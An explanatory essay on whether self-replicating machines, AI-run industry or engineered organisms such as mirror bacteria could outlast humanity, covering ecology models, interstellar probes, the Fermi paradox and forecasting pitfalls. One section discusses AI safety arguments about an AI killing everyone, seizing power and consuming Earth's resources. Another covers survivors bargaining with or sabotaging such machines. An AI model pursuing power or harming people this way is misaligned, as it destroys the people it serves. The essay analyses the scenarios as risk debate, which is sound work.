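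Separate resources don't always protect the weaker side, though. Suppose each machine takes up only 0.5 wildlife places, but a fuel that no organism can use, such as uranium, raises the machines' carrying capacity to 300. A full population of machines would then take up 150 wildlife places, and wildlife would vanish.

A competitor can also do harm without consuming anything. *Optimal Control of Lantana camara* (2025) applies equations like these to an invasive shrub that hinders other plants partly by encouraging harmful microbes in the soil. Waste heat from a machine industry would also count towards *b*. Nobody can measure *a* or *b* for machines that don't exist, so the equations can't be used to forecast which side would win.

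### Panels and leaves

Machines and organisms would both use land, sunlight, fresh water and some of the same elements. The overlap in elements is fairly small, because living things are mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and often run short of phosphorus, while machines are mostly iron, aluminium, silicon and copper. Chip factories and cooling systems need water, but machines could purify seawater. Land and the light that falls on it would be the hardest to share.

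Solar panels are much better than plants at capturing sunlight. A typical modern panel turns 20 to 24% of it into electricity. Most crops store 1% or less over a year, and the theoretical limit for plants is about 5 or 6%. On a square metre that receives 200 watts on average, a 20% panel yields 40 watts, while most crops store about 2 watts or less.

The comparison overstates the panel's advantage, because the plant's 2 watts are already stored as chemical energy and are what remains after the plant has met its own energy needs. But even if the machines lost half of their electricity in turning it into fuel or materials, they would still get ten times as much energy as the plant from the same area of land.

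Organisms are far better than machines at repairing and copying themselves. A tree seals its wounds, replaces its leaves and makes seeds from air, water and small amounts of minerals at outdoor temperatures. Making a silicon solar panel requires melting silicon at more than 1,400 °C, and a cracked panel stays cracked until something replaces it. One seed on bare ground can start a forest. In a wet climate, plants would probably cover an unattended solar farm within a few years.

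The efficiency of solar panels helps only machines that are supported by a whole working industry. No machine now in use would have that support without people, so if people vanished tomorrow, wildlife would have no machine competitors.

Another toolmaking animal could conceivably evolve after humans. Bell's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports the journalist Alan Weisman's guess that baboons have a reasonable chance, perhaps with help from tools they found. The Conversation's *What species would become dominant on Earth if humans died out?* gives more reason for doubt, because only humans, of all the animals that have arguably dominated the Earth, have been this intelligent. The machines would have rusted away long before baboons learned to use them.

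### Invaders with no relatives

*The Next Evolution* compares physical replicators to invasive species and concludes that they could be far worse. Rats and weeds share their basic biochemistry with the life they invade, but evolving machines would be "alien species in the very strongest sense". Even simple machines might deprive living things of matter, energy and space. If they diversified faster than organisms do, they could form a separate ecosystem that dissolved ours.

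The lack of shared biochemistry would protect machines from disease and from nearly all biting animals, but it would also make it harder for them to get materials. A rat that lands on an island can eat the eggs it finds there, but a machine would not find ready-made parts such as copper wire. Unless its designers had built it to digest living matter, like the replicators Freitas studied, it would have to bring its whole supply chain with it.

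A newcomer can establish itself in an ecosystem even if it didn't evolve alongside the species there. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) quotes the ecologist Daniel Janzen's suggestion that much of the Earth's surface may be occupied by organisms with almost no shared evolutionary history. On Ascension Island in the Atlantic, a mountain that was nearly bare two centuries ago now has a forest consisting mostly of plants that people brought from different continents.

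Still, many introduced species fail. As a rough rule, one in ten establishes itself in the wild and one in ten of those becomes a pest, although birds and mammals succeed much more often. Some newcomers arrive in the wrong climate or without a partner they need, such as a pollinator. Others find little food because resident species already eat it. In *Models of Ecological Fitting*, how hard it is to invade depends on the invader and on the population and diversity of the resident community.

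Small groups of founders can also die out through bad luck. Take machines with an average copy time of two years and an average life of six, which would normally multiply quickly. If copying and breakdowns happen at random, the chance that a single founder's lineage eventually dies out is

copy time ÷ lifetime = 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3

If one founder's line has a 1/3 chance of dying out, the chance that all five founders' lines die out independently is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. With a copy time of four years, the chance would be 67% for one founder and 13% for five. A handful of scavenging robots could therefore easily fail, while isolated accidents would pose little threat to an industry with thousands of sites. Taylor and Dorin thought large evolving machines were the least likely kind of replicator to appear soon.

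### Would nature outlast the AI?

Some writers on AI safety argue that an AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards, using sunlight and atoms for its own projects. It would push other species aside much as people have done, only faster, and in the extreme version of the argument it would dismantle the whole planet for material. These writers therefore think it would be a mistake to take comfort, as people who worry about nuclear war sometimes do, in the thought that forests would reclaim the cities.

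Critics reply that the AI might care about nature at least a little. Many people value conservation, so an AI trained on human writing could pick up some version of that goal. The AI might also give up little by sparing the Earth, since the planet receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

The usual answer is that an AI with even enough kindness to spare nature would probably have spared some people too. If so, there are few scenarios in which everybody dies and the forests survive. Critics can point to one, in which an AI might be able to seize power only by killing everyone, and then have no reason to fear the wildlife. One supporter of the pessimistic view and one critic have given estimates, none of them based on a calculation. The supporter puts the chance that nature survives an AI-caused extinction below 0.1%. The critic guessed about 1%, but gave tens of per cent for cases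 in which most people die and a few are kept alive.

The argument about the Sun's light applies only to machines that can already use the light that misses the Earth. Until they leave, they have only the Earth's resources. Nature reserves would not be enough to protect wildlife, because waste heat from industry outside the reserves would still warm them. To save the forests, a growing industry would have to limit its total energy use as well as leave them standing.

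However, the pessimists assume that the AI's industry keeps growing. If that industry stalled because it lacked an essential part, most wildlife would survive. Microbes would be especially hard to eliminate, since some live kilometres deep in rock and some can grow at 122 °C.

### Life that needs no factories

An engineered organism could compete with wildlife without any industry to support it. The most alarming proposed example is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

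Many molecules in living things have a handedness, meaning they could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and all these molecules would have to change handedness at the same time.

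Mirror life once seemed attractive because it looked safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned that the same separateness could make it dangerous. According to the group's paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create such an organism.

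Their concern is that the usual checks on bacteria depend on molecules that fit together, and would fail if one of the molecules were the wrong way round:

- **Viruses** kill more bacteria than anything else does, but could not copy themselves inside a mirror cell.
- **Grazing microbes** might swallow mirror bacteria without being able to digest them.
- **Immune systems** in animals and plants mostly recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules.

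Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply inside the body instead. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Food would limit the growth of mirror bacteria, because most sugars and proteins in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. They would depend mainly on simple nutrients that have no handedness. In their review *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) judge that soil, fresh water and hosts' bodies contain enough of these nutrients for mirror bacteria to grow, though more slowly than their rivals. They also expect the bacteria to evolve a broader diet. Natural predators would adapt more slowly, because they would gain little from digesting mirror cells until those cells were common.

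### Less food, fewer enemies

The main sceptical study is *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), by Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues. It models mirror organisms entering an established ecosystem and concludes that they are highly unlikely to become widespread, because residents would outcompete them for food. In the simplest model in its supplement, residents and newcomers share one recycled nutrient. While the newcomers are rare, their growth rate is

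resident death rate × (newcomer uptake ÷ resident uptake) − newcomer death rate

If residents die at a rate of 1 per day and newcomers absorb the nutrient half as well, the newcomers can spread only if they die less than half as fast as the residents. At a death rate of 0.3 per day, they grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per day and double every three and a half days. At 0.6 per day, they shrink and disappear. In an example from another of the models, a tenth of the recycled food suits both sides equally and the newcomers use the rest half as well, so they must die at less than 55% of the residents' rate.

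In July, six scientists, five of whom had signed the 2024 warning, published a reply, *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They object that many of the study's main models give newcomers and natives the same death rate, so a newcomer with less food and no other advantage is bound to lose. When the models include predators that attack only the natives, the newcomers can invade. The scientists add that viruses and grazers are major causes of bacterial death in surface waters and living soils, and that invasions are common even in the species-rich tropics.

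The reply is convincing about the models, and according to the study's own supplement, a mirror cell could win if it escaped enough predators. But equations can't show how much lower its death rate would be in a real pond or lung.

Some immune defences would still work against mirror bacteria. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out that antibodies can recognise the anthrax bacterium's outer coat, which contains mirror-image amino acids. They suggest that the danger might be smaller if mirror life already existed unnoticed among the many microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory, but they know of no evidence that it does. They still conclude that the risks of making it far outweigh the benefits. Cooper and Sweere add that immune cells could attack mirror bacteria with reactive forms of oxygen, which have no handedness. But they describe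 two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system and kill 40% or more of patients despite treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

The role of predators is similarly disputed. According to a technical report that accompanied the 2024 warning, quoted in a reply to the online post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, a handful of mutations could not give grazers all the enzymes they lack. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants listed survival in the wild, access to food and vulnerability to predators as open questions, and one said that significant evidence for judging the threat is lacking.

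The dispute helps test Taylor and Dorin's argument about alien invaders. A chemically foreign invader loses both its enemies and its food, and which loss matters more depends on the place. Both effects would be stronger for a metal machine, because it would have no predators and almost no food.

If mirror bacteria spread after a collapse, survivors would face them without drug factories or hospitals. The bacteria could not infect machines, so a self-sufficient industry might suffer less harm than people or wildlife.

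### Xenobots

Artificial organisms do not necessarily persist. In 2021 American researchers reported that xenobots, tiny clusters of living frog cells, could reproduce in a dish. The swimming clusters pushed loose frog cells into piles, and some of the piles grew into new clusters that did the same.

Simple round clusters copied themselves for at most two generations. A computer search found a shape resembling Pac-Man that raised the maximum to four. The offspring tended to get smaller until they could no longer gather a pile big enough to produce another generation.

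Xenobots assembled their offspring from loose cells that researchers supplied. They could not make these cells and had no source of them outside the laboratory. The offspring also did not inherit the shape that made their parents better at replicating. Without people to refill the dish, a xenobot population would die out within weeks. A mirror bacterium would be a much greater danger because it could make all its own parts.

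### What survivors might do

After a collapse, some of the machines' competitors would be human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argues that people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out that complete extinction would be very hard, though not impossible, to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep working without human support while society collapsed.

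A population of 800,000 could not run a modern economy. A city that once had a million people would have about 100 left. If the number of survivors worldwide grew by 2% a year, which is fast, it would take about 160 years to reach 20 million. That is at the low end of the tens of millions of workers on whom today's AI is thought to depend, and by then the old chips would be useless. A collapse that killed 90% of people would leave 800 million, which is enough in principle, but most of them would be busy growing food.

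What survivors did about the machines would depend on what the machines could do for them or to them.

| Survivors might | Most likely if |
|---|---|
| Repair machines | The machines provide something useful, such as clean water, and simple parts will fix them |
| Strip them for materials | The machines are broken or do nothing for people |
| Switch them off or wreck them | The machines take farmland or water, and people can reach a site that the rest depend on |
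| Work for them | The machines still need human labour and can pay with food, medicine or protection |
| Rebuild human industry | Enough people, spare food and technical knowledge survive |

Scavenging and sabotage could wipe out a slow-growing population of machines. If people remove a fixed share of the machines every year, the growth rule for machines gains a third term:

growth rate = 1/copy time − 1/lifetime − share removed per year

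If each machine takes four years to copy itself and lasts six, people would have to remove more than about 8% of the machines a year to shrink the population. If copying takes two years, they would have to remove more than a third. A few determined villages might manage to remove about 330 machines a year from a population of a thousand, but they could not remove 330,000 a year from a million. Wrecking the only chip plant would take far less effort, if they knew where it was and could get in.

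Survivors might prefer to make a deal with the machines. Butler expected machines to treat their human servants well, at least for as long as the machines needed them. People would have bargaining power if only they could do some essential job. But an AI would have strong reason to automate that job, and workers who helped it build the robots to do so would be giving up their bargaining power.

Whether people or machines rebuilt first would depend mostly on how complete the machines' industry was when the collapse came. A self-sufficient industry that doubled every two years could grow a millionfold in 40 years, while a human population growing by 2% a year would slightly more than double. Survivors would therefore have their best chance of stopping the machines in the first few years, when they would also be struggling to feed themselves.

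If the machines couldn't make their own chips, as today's machines can't, they would wear out over a few decades. Surviving people could take centuries to recover and still outlast them, using the ruins as a source of refined metal. A recovered civilisation might eventually develop self-replicating machines again. If humans went extinct, this could happen only if another species learned to build them.

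## Expansion into space

An industry that doubled every two years would reach the Earth's energy and heat limits in less than 30 years. Moving into space would postpone those limits, because the Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much light as the Earth receives. But an industry using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would need the Sun's whole output after another 31 doublings, or 62 years. To keep growing after that, it would have to reach other stars.

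A population of self-replicating machines could also stop growing and stay in the Solar System. But if several lineages shared the Solar System and only one sent machines to other stars, that lineage could eventually outnumber all the rest. Machines that planned far enough ahead would have another reason to leave. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, points out that the Sun will brighten and finally shrink to a white dwarf, so a population would have to go elsewhere to outlast it.

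### What a probe would have to do

Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a self-copying starship by enlarging a British design for a fusion-powered one. It weighs 10.7 million tonnes, of which 94% is fuel. A trip to Barnard's star, six light years away, would go like this:

1. The probe accelerates for four years to 12% of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for four.
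2. It goes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne "seed" there.
3. Over 500 years, the seed builds a factory.
4. The factory gathers 560,000 tonnes of building material, plus 10 million tonnes of fusion fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. It completes a new probe every 500 years.

The seed would need both production closure and material closure on a moon its designers had never seen, and nobody has achieved either on Earth. Freitas meant the design only to show that such a probe was plausible, and estimated some of its materials from what American industry used in the 1970s. Finding raw materials may be easier. Ellery argues that most stars in the Galaxy's disc have rocky bodies with enough metal for a probe to copy itself.

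If people died out before any machines could do all this, nothing able to copy itself would leave the Solar System, though spacecraft already on their way out would keep drifting.

### Crossing the Galaxy

Suppose that probes travel 10 light years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, and take 400 years to copy themselves at each stop. Each hop then takes 500 years in all. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years wide, so crossing it takes 10,000 generations and 5 million years. The general rule is

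crossing time = (width ÷ hop) × (hop ÷ speed + copy time)

| Hop | Speed (share of light speed) | Copy time | Generations | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10% | 400 years | 10,000 | 5 million years |
| 10 light years | 1% | 400 years | 10,000 | 14 million years |
| 10 light years | 1% | 4,000 years | 10,000 | 50 million years |
| 100 light years | 10% | 400 years | 1,000 | 1.4 million years |

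Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates of between 4 million and 300 million years for probes to fill the Galaxy. For comparison, 50 million years is only about 1% of the Earth's age.

Spreading through the galaxy would take probes a long time because of the distance between stars, not the number of copies needed. After 37 doublings, one probe would become more than 100 billion, roughly one for every star. If half of all probes fail in accidents on the way, each stop has to launch more than two for the population to grow. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that hazards like these could restrict the spread of probes much as they restrict the spread of living species, though some probes might still get a long way.

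### Tipler's argument and the reply

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used this kind of calculation to argue that no other intelligent species exists in the Galaxy. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, Tipler thought that any species interested in contacting other stars would eventually build self-copying probes. Such a probe would let its owners use every resource in the system where it landed, and they could radio it instructions for newer devices. A single species that did this at any time in the past few billion years could have filled the Galaxy by now. Since no probes are here, Tipler concluded that nobody ever sent any. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) extends the conclusion to the neighbouring galaxies.

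Wiley estimated how many probes should be in the Solar System if civilisations were common. If between 100,000 and 10 billion societies have existed in the Galaxy (counting colonies), at least a tenth of them sent out probes, and each mission reached at least 1% of the stars, the Solar System should now contain between 100 and 100 billion probes. Wiley calls this result absurd and uses it to show how hard it is to explain the absence of probes.

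The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that sensible builders would never release self-replicating probes, because a copying error might produce probes that exceeded their limits or attacked their makers. Ellery cites their estimate that unrestrained probes could consume the whole Galaxy within 150 generations, number about 10⁴⁷, and then consume one another.

Tipler had already suggested designing probes so that any altered copy would fail to work. Wiley compares the risk of runaway probes to that of cancer. Visiting every star would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body makes 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison is less reassuring than Wiley suggests, because many people do get cancer, and a runaway probe could spread to every star, while a person's cancer cannot spread to anyone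 else.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) raises a better objection. Members of a civilisation disagree, and once the technology was good enough, a small group could launch a probe that everybody else had forbidden. Sagan and Newman's argument holds only if every such group in every civilisation refrains.

### When the builders are dead

Their reply fails for machines whose builders are dead, because it relies on somebody deciding not to launch. Probes already on their way would continue, as Wiley notes, since each carries everything it needs for the mission. They would lose only the radio updates that Tipler had in mind. A self-sufficient industry left on Earth could also build probes that its makers had refused to build.

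Cautious builders could equip probes with restrictions that would outlast the builders themselves. Ellery suggests a counter that stops a lineage after a fixed number of generations, like the limit on how often most human cells can divide. A limit of 100 generations would keep probes within 1,000 light years of home if each generation travelled 10 light years. Accurate copying could preserve the counter for a very long time. But if it ever failed in one probe, that probe's descendants would keep replicating after all the others had stopped, with nobody left to intervene.

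A version of Sagan and Newman's argument could still apply to the machines. An intelligent industry might decide that altered descendants were too dangerous and keep all its factories at home. It would probably have to be a singleton to enforce this, since any independent faction could launch a probe. Survivors of a collapse might wreck a launch site on Earth if they reached it in time, but they could do nothing about factories on the Moon.

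### Probes that wear down

Other writers have suggested that probes would fail on their own. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers the errors that tools pass on to the tools they make. These errors could build up even if the error rate in copying design files stayed well below the error threshold.

In Kowald's model of self-replicating probes, each generation works 95% as well as the one before. Copying slows as performance declines, and stops once performance falls to 10% of the original. A probe initially takes roughly 500 years to copy itself, and travel to the next star, 5 light years away, takes another 500 years. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They stop spreading after about 45 generations, 225 light years from their starting point.

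Kowald chose the 5% figure for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the same formula's results for smaller losses.

| Performance lost per generation | Generations before copying stops | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 light years |
| 1% | 229 | about 1,100 light years |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | about 11,500 light years |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | about 115,000 light years |

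With a loss of 0.01%, the probes would cross the Galaxy before failing. Ellery answers that precise measurement and calibration could keep the machinery from degrading at all.

Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid breaking down, but doubts that anyone would build such a probe. Even if its builders did not age, they might live only a few thousand years, and they would want results within their lifetimes. A probe with fewer quality checks could copy itself sooner, so the builders would choose speed over lasting accuracy.

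Kowald's account of what mortal builders might do is reasonable, and if they died out after launching cheap probes, those probes could well stall. But it doesn't apply to machines that design their own probes, because they would have no human lifespan to plan around. Selection would also work against Kowald's conclusion if some probes copied themselves more accurately than others, because the more accurate lineages would still be copying themselves after the others had stopped.

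### Probes that prey on other probes

A mutant probe might copy itself faster by dismantling other probes than by mining, because probes already contain refined metal and finished parts. Some writers have proposed that such predators keep the number of probes too low for anyone to notice.

Forgan tested this by simulating 500 stars in a ring around the Galaxy's centre. Each star could support up to 20,000 ordinary probes ("prey"), and prey and predators travelled between neighbouring stars. The predators could reproduce only by consuming prey. In most runs the numbers rose and fell before settling, although they kept fluctuating when conditions differed from star to star. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so Forgan concluded that predators do not explain why we see no probes.

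In the basic case of Forgan's equations, the populations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Predators keep the prey at 5% of the number a star could support, but every star still has probes. It is unclear whether astronomers would notice 1,000 probes in the Solar System.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object to Forgan's assumption that predator probes starve without prey, because a mutant probe could probably still mine raw materials. When their model allows for this, the predators drive the original probes extinct and then multiply about as fast as the originals would have, so mutant probes fill the Galaxy instead.

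Their model leaves out distance, which would help the original probes. Wiley points out that probes at the edge of the expansion are already moving outward at top speed. Predators with the same engines would have trouble catching up because they also have to stop and copy themselves. Predators might therefore take over the interior while the original design survived at the edge, at least until the probes ran out of new stars.

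All the birth and death rates in both models are invented. The models are useful mainly for showing that predation alone does not necessarily stop an expansion.

### The race at the frontier

Besides predators, competition for unclaimed stars could influence which probes spread. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that this competition would favour colonists who give up everything else for speed. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that colonies act independently, that whoever reaches a star first keeps it, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to take effect.

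If a colony's resources double every 50 years and it can launch 100 probes after 400 years, it founds 10 new colonies when nine in ten probes fail on the way. A rival that launches only 10 probes founds one colony on average, but it needs a tenth of the resources and can launch 166 years sooner. If travel takes 100 years, each of the rival's hops takes 334 years instead of 500. After 10,000 years, the rival's descendants are about 300 light years from home, while the first colony's are only 200 light years away. The first colony has more descendants, but they keep arriving at stars that are already occupied.

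Any colony that could still multiply at the frontier could instead trade some of that growth for speed and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that the trade continues until there is nothing left to give up, so the colonies at the very front settle for the greatest value of

distance per hop ÷ time per hop

at which each colony still founds, on average, one more. They launch vast numbers of probes and lose nearly all of them. Tough probes are therefore extremely valuable. By Hanson's reckoning, a million probes that can penetrate twice as far are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

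Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who had inherited the frontier's preferences would take whatever supported fast growth and move on quickly, with little interest in building anything to last. In some versions of the model, they also do best to wait until growth slows at home before launching, which for machines on Earth could mean when they reached the planet's limits.

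The conclusion depends on many generations. *Space races* replies that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. If probes travelled a long way from a single starting point, there would be few generations and the founders' goals might survive. Colonists could also copy the behaviour of those at the frontier without adopting their values. Machines that wanted to build museums could race to colonise stars first and build the museums afterwards, if their goals had not changed by then.

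Coordination could prevent the race. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during the crucial period. For machines, that period would probably be before the first launch, because distance would make any agreement hard to enforce afterwards.

### What an empty sky can tell us

Astronomers have found no sign of such expansion. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. An industry that captured most of a star's light would have to radiate that energy as heat, but Ellery reports that infrared searches have found no such glow.

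The strength of the evidence that the absence of observed alien machines gives about whether machines outlive their makers depends on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose *N* civilisations arose early enough for their machines to have reached us, and each had a chance *p* of leaving behind expanding machines that we would notice. The chance that we would see none is then (1 − *p*)^*N*.

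| Chance of leaving visible machines | 1 civilisation | 100 civilisations | 10,000 civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

The empty sky is strong evidence that civilisations rarely leave such machines if there have been 10,000 civilisations, but it is no evidence of what our own machines might do if there have been none. Nobody knows the number, and an average can be misleading. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* warns against multiplying single best guesses when the uncertainty is this large. For example, a 10% chance of 1,000 civilisations and a 90% chance of none gives an average of 100, but an empty sky is still the most likely outcome. Including other galaxies adds more places where civilisations could have arisen. *Eternity in Six Hours*, a study of travel between galaxies, argues that this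 makes it harder to believe that alien life is common but happens to be missing from ours.

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) attributes the apparent emptiness of space to a filter between dead matter and lasting life that expands beyond its home planet. Something makes the whole process extremely unlikely, but we can't tell whether the hard part is behind us or ahead. The self-destruction of civilisations, a common explanation, would account for the emptiness only if their machines usually stopped working too or never spread into space. If AI regularly killed its makers and then expanded through the galaxy, the galaxy would not look empty.

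*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that few civilisations survive long enough to build an independent machine industry in space, and that those which do may expand in ways that are hard to see. The first claim fits with how difficult it is for machines to make all their own parts without people. The second is harder to test, and it requires either that every lineage restrain itself or that using more energy would bring no benefit. One possible reason for the latter comes from Hanson's model, in which hurried colonists might leave most starlight unused because collecting it would take too long. But the model also predicts a visible wall of activity at the frontier, wherever that now is, and nobody has seen one.

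Our Solar System is weaker evidence against self-replicating probes than it seems. If probes had dismantled the Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice. Less destructive probes might have left artefacts, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) finds that scientists have paid relatively little attention to looking for them nearby. The Dawn spacecraft saw none on Vesta or Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, and the bright spots on Ceres are probably ice and salt. Ellery recommends looking on the Moon, where a probe might have run nuclear reactors that left unusual proportions of certain isotopes in the soil. Traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes.

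## How much weight such forecasts can bear

Astronomers have found no alien replicators, and engineers have not built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. Most claims about machines that outlive humanity therefore concern things nobody has observed, which gives sceptics considerable reason to doubt them.

### The objection from speculation

More than 70 years ago, von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself, but every physical example still relies on people for its parts. The scenario joins many uncertain steps, and evidence for one step doesn't support the next. Microsoft's servers lasted well on the seabed, but that doesn't make it more likely that robots could manufacture new ones. Much of the imagery comes from fiction. Lem's novel about swarms of tiny machines appeared 22 years before Drexler's warning about grey goo. Vivid details make a story feel more likely,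 even though each added detail can only lower its probability.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept part of this objection, agreeing that stories about future AI can become more detailed than the evidence warrants. They reply that research supports some of the mechanisms in those stories, such as the way a failure in one network can bring down others. But they want separate evidence for every step, because it is far easier to show that a failure can spread than that humanity could never recover from it. By that standard, experiments with evolving programs support the claim that copied machines could evolve, but not that they could run a chip plant.

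### Multiplying the steps

Suppose machines would have to do five things to displace wildlife after human extinction: keep working without human maintenance, make all their own parts, copy themselves faster than they break, adapt as conditions change, and outcompete wildlife for land and light. If the five are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%.

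| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% | 60% |

The estimate depends heavily on how the forecaster divides the scenario into steps. A sceptic who split "make every part" into chips, motors and metals would have seven steps instead of five. At 50% each, the combined probability would fall from 3% to 0.8%, even though the sceptic had learned nothing new about machines.

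Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won it, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

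Dividing an outcome into many steps can make it look too unlikely, and Yudkowsky blames three habits for this. People forget to ask how likely each step would be if the earlier ones had succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes anything look nearly impossible.

### Steps that depend on one another

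The correct rule for a chain of steps is

chance of all = chance of A × chance of B given A × chance of C given A and B × …

The difference can be large. Suppose people are equally likely to die out before or after machines become self-sufficient. If they die out before, the machines have a 5% chance at each of the five steps. If they die out after, the chance is 95%. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and plain multiplication gives 3%. The true figure is

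½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 39%

Machines that manage one step are probably self-sufficient already, which makes the next step about 90% likely and the later ones about 95%.

Dependence between steps can also make their combined probability lower than multiplication suggests. After a collapse, survivors who knew how to repair the machines would also know how to wreck them, so the skills that kept the machines running in the early years might later be used against them. At the extreme, if two steps each had a 50% chance but could never both happen, multiplication would give 25% when the true chance of both was zero.

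Artificial replicators might also outlast people by any of several routes, such as a self-sufficient industry, an engineered microbe or a band of scavenging robots. If each of these three had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. The hardest step for machines is making all their own parts, which the microbe could already do because all cells can.

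Counting routes can mislead as badly as counting steps, though. Twenty far-fetched routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one works. If 5% was only a cautious guess and the real figure was 0.5%, that chance would be about 10%.

Some people dispute that multiplying the probabilities of steps is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. One election doesn't settle the matter either, because events with a 2% chance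 sometimes happen.

Kaufman's defence seems right, within limits. Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but people find that hard to do. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of several premises and lists much the same dangers in doing so as Yudkowsky does. He tries to counter them by redoing the argument with fewer premises and by asking how likely things are to go well instead of badly. Someone who gave machines a 3% chance of displacing wildlife could apply the second check by asking whether they were really 97% sure that something would stop the machines.

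### When the calculation is wrong

A careful calculation can still rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full chance of an event is

(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

When the calculated probability is tiny, nearly all of the real risk can come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Ord and colleagues used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case, but the point applies equally to copying design files. For machines that compare five versions of each file, the figure of one error in 100 million years holds only if errors are independent. If there is a 1% chance that all five versions share a fault that lets an error through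 once a century, the expected rate rises to about one error in 10,000 years, almost entirely because of that 1% chance.

Very small probabilities deserve suspicion whichever side they support, including a sceptic's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance that machines could ever sustain themselves. Work in this field does contain errors, such as the mismatched totals in Freitas's paper on ecophagy.

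### What happened to grey goo

Grey goo is the most famous scenario of this kind. In the 40 years since it was proposed, no runaway replicator has appeared, and neither have the molecular factories that were supposed to make one possible.

Drexler sketched grey goo as a worst case, not a prediction. He explains in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) that he did so because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits of nanotechnology that they would ignore the dangers. He came to regret the name, and thought that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. The scare also did some harm to science, because researchers who wanted to distance their work from grey goo started to deny, wrongly in his view, that the original ideas were possible.

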